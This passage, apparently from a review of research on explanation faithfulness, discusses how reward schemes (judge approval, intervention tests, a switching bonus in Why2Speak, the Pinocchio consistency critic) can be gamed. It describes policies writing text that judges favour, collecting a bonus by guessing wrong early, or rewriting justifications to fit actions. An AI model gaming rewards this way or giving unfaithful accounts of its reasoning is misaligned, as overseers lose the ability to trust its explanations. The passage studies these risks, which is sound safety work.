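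These counterexamples show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. The researchers reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one plausible network on which it fails. They also think plain training might produce a direct translator, since the network already contains the understanding that a translator needs. They are more hopeful about penalizing computation than about the remedies they considered earlier, because cleverly chosen training cases might make simulating a person require too much computation.

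### Training on a judge's approval

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* shows the effect approval can have by comparing versions of a driving policy that writes a description and justification before its path. One version learned only from the error in the path. Another also received a reward when a vision-language model judged that its reasoning matched an expert's.

Training with the judge made the text more accurate in ordinary scenes from Germany, where 76.9% of descriptions fitted the scene, compared with 51.7% for the version without a judge. The researchers then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The judge-trained policy wrote a suitable response in six of them (9.1%), compared with 11 (16.7%) for the other version. These counts are small, and another AI model scored the responses, but the results are compatible with the worry that a policy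 can learn to write what experts usually write without becoming better at describing unusual situations.

Text can also move closer to what a judge would approve even when training doesn't reward that. In *Why2Speak*, stated reasons matched the correct ones more often after training that rewarded only correct decisions, but the decisions did not clearly depend more on the reasoning. The increase in matches may be noise, because two people who categorized the stated reason in 120 of the texts agreed only 38.3% of the time.

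Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also make explanations more faithful in some settings, according to a 2025 finding by McMillan and colleagues cited in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026). If a policy acts for reasons that a judge would recognise, rewarding convincing explanations also rewards true ones. The risk of rewarding false explanations is greatest when the judge would never guess the real reason, such as a habit of following the left-hand wall.

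### Rewarding explanations that pass a test

An experimenter can use an intervention instead of a judge's opinion, which can reveal influences that no observer would suspect. Cheah and colleagues used such interventions to train two language models with eight billion parameters each. They recorded a model's answer to a question, inserted a word or phrase into the question, and checked whether the answer changed. For example, suppose a question describes Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to help. Adding that Jordan "secretly" stayed late might change the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit.

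The model then explains its new answer in a separate step. The reward is

r = 1 if (the answer changed) = (the explanation mentions the insertion), and 0 otherwise

An explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer and omit it otherwise. Half the training examples contained an insertion that changed the answer, so always mentioning insertions or never mentioning them would earn at most half the possible reward.

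The researchers measured success by the correlation between influence and mention, which started near zero. After training on random words, it rose to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3 on new questions. If influence and mention each occur in half of the cases, these correlations mean that they agree about 77% and 70% of the time. For biasing phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported correlations were 0.664 and 0.607. The paper gives the same figures for a different kind of training, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

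In that other training, the models learned from labelled examples to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became good at this for random words, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552. But when the researchers asked them to explain an answer, they still did not mention the influence.

The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to unseen question sets, but hardly at all to other kinds of insertion. Llama, trained on random words, reached a correlation of 0.178 on biasing phrases, but training on biasing phrases did not help with random words. Qwen3 showed no transfer in either direction. The models seem to have learned to report the kind of influence they trained on rather than influences in general.

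The test also covers only the inserted factor. In the lamp rooms, a head with this training might learn to mention the lamp exactly when moving it changes the robot's turn, and still never mention the door. And the scoring checks only whether a form of the inserted word appears, not how the explanation uses it, so "secretly made no difference" would count as a mention.

Doi and colleagues used constructed explanations instead of a reward. They erased each word of a text in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer:

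influence of word w = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without w)

This word was the basis for three types of explanation. An *attribution* names the word, a *redaction* repeats the text with the word blanked out, and a *counterfactual* replaces the word with one that should reverse the answer. The models learned to imitate these examples. An explanation passed the test if the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

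| Larger model, sentiment task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type. The low percentages for attribution are less disappointing than they look, because removing a single word often doesn't change an answer. Even the constructed explanations passed only 30.4% of the time for this model.

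Training on one type of explanation often improved the others. For instance, models that had learned to name important words on the sentiment task also got better at editing a text to reverse their answer. Transfer to new tasks was reliable only for attribution, with gains of 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. The results give some support to the idea that models learn a general skill, though it depends on how the model has to express it.

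Neither study shows whether the explanations improved or the decisions changed to suit them. Cheah and colleagues took their influence labels from each model before training and did not update them. They warn that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards those labels. In Doi and colleagues' study, a model whose answers became easier to flip would also score higher, even if it named the same words as before.

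### A bonus for changing the decision

*Why2Speak* rewards a model for depending on its own reasoning. The model follows a group conversation and decides at a given moment whether to speak or stay silent. It writes its reasoning first and earns

r = c × (1 + 0.3d)

Here c is 1 if the final decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and d is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway changes the model's decision and 0 if it doesn't. When the model should speak, the possible rewards are as follows.

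| Decision after part of the reasoning | Final decision | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | Speak | 1 |
| Stay silent | Speak | 1.3 |
| Speak | Stay silent | 0 |
| Stay silent | Stay silent | 0 |

A policy could collect the bonus, which is meant to favor reasoning that makes a difference, by guessing the wrong answer early and switching to the right one later. The formula doesn't depend on the text's content. Suppose the model speaks because someone has given the wrong deadline. Text about the deadline and text about the friendly mood would both earn 1.3, as long as the decision switched before the end.

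The bonus could even reward worse decisions. A policy that is right 80% of the time and never switches earns an average reward of 0.8, while one that always switches and is right only 65% of the time earns 0.65 × 1.3 = 0.845.

The training method strengthens this incentive because it compares eight attempts at the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are correct and none switches, every attempt scores 1 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If one switches, it scores 0.26 above the group's average of 1.04, so training makes switching more likely even though the decision was already correct.

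The paper's checks suggest that the trained policies learned little from the bonus, good or bad. Cutting the original model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without real reasoning, this model tends to speak at almost every opportunity, so disrupting the text can change a decision regardless of what the text said. The gap of 12.6 percentage points is a better measure of how much the content matters, because it shows how many fewer decisions change when half of the real reasoning is kept.

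The researchers measured the same gap after three separate training runs with each reward.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus the bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 |

No run exceeded the untrained model's 12.6 points. The runs with the bonus varied less, but two runs with the same reward could differ by 18 points, so three runs with each reward are too few to show that the bonus helped. Comparing only one run of each could have suggested a clear success or a clear failure.

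The researchers also used probes to find when the decision forms. Before the reasoning began, a probe of the original model's activations predicted the decision about as well as a classifier given only the conversation (0.66 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance). Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe still did no better, but at the end it reached 0.98. Cutting the reasoning in half therefore usually interrupts the model before it has decided, so a policy can earn the bonus without deliberately guessing early. Before the reasoning began, the policies trained with the bonus showed no more sign of a decision than the original model did.

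### Rewarding the policy for text that fits

The driving policy in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* also produces its text and its path with one network, so a reward for good text can change how it drives. Besides the version with a judge, the researchers trained one with a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that estimates whether two parts of the output are consistent. It checks five links, such as whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the justification. The policy's reward is

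r = −(path error) + Σ λ log c

where c is the critic's probability that a link is consistent, λ is that link's weight, and the sum covers all five links.

Suppose the policy writes "slow down for the cyclist" but plans a path that speeds up, and the critic gives the link between them a probability of 0.1. Raising that probability to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the sum before weighting. The policy can do this by braking, which would make the words true, or by writing a new justification that fits the path, such as "the road is clear". Only the links to the scene could show that the new justification is false.

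The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country that was not in the training data.

| Training | Path error | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Path and judge | 4.28 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Path and critic | 4.32 | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Rewarding the path alone made the output more consistent, so better driving accounts for some of the improvement. Adding the critic raised consistency by another 18 percentage points, while the path error rose by about 4%. But when the researchers rewarded text that helped predict the final path, only 25.0% of outputs were fully consistent, fewer than before reinforcement learning.

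The 61.4% may overstate the improvement. Google's Gemini labelled the examples that trained the critic and also scored the final results, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. Gemini's judgments did match the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of a sample, depending on the link. The policy also seems to have picked up the critic's weaknesses. The critic was least accurate on the two links involving the scene description, and the judge-trained policy did better on both.

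In the test with added hazards, the critic-trained policy responded suitably in both its written reasoning and its path in five of the 66 scenes, compared with three for the version that learned from the path alone. A difference of two scenes is too small to establish an advantage. The test also changed the scene rather than editing the written reasoning, so even a suitable response doesn't show whether that reasoning affected the path.
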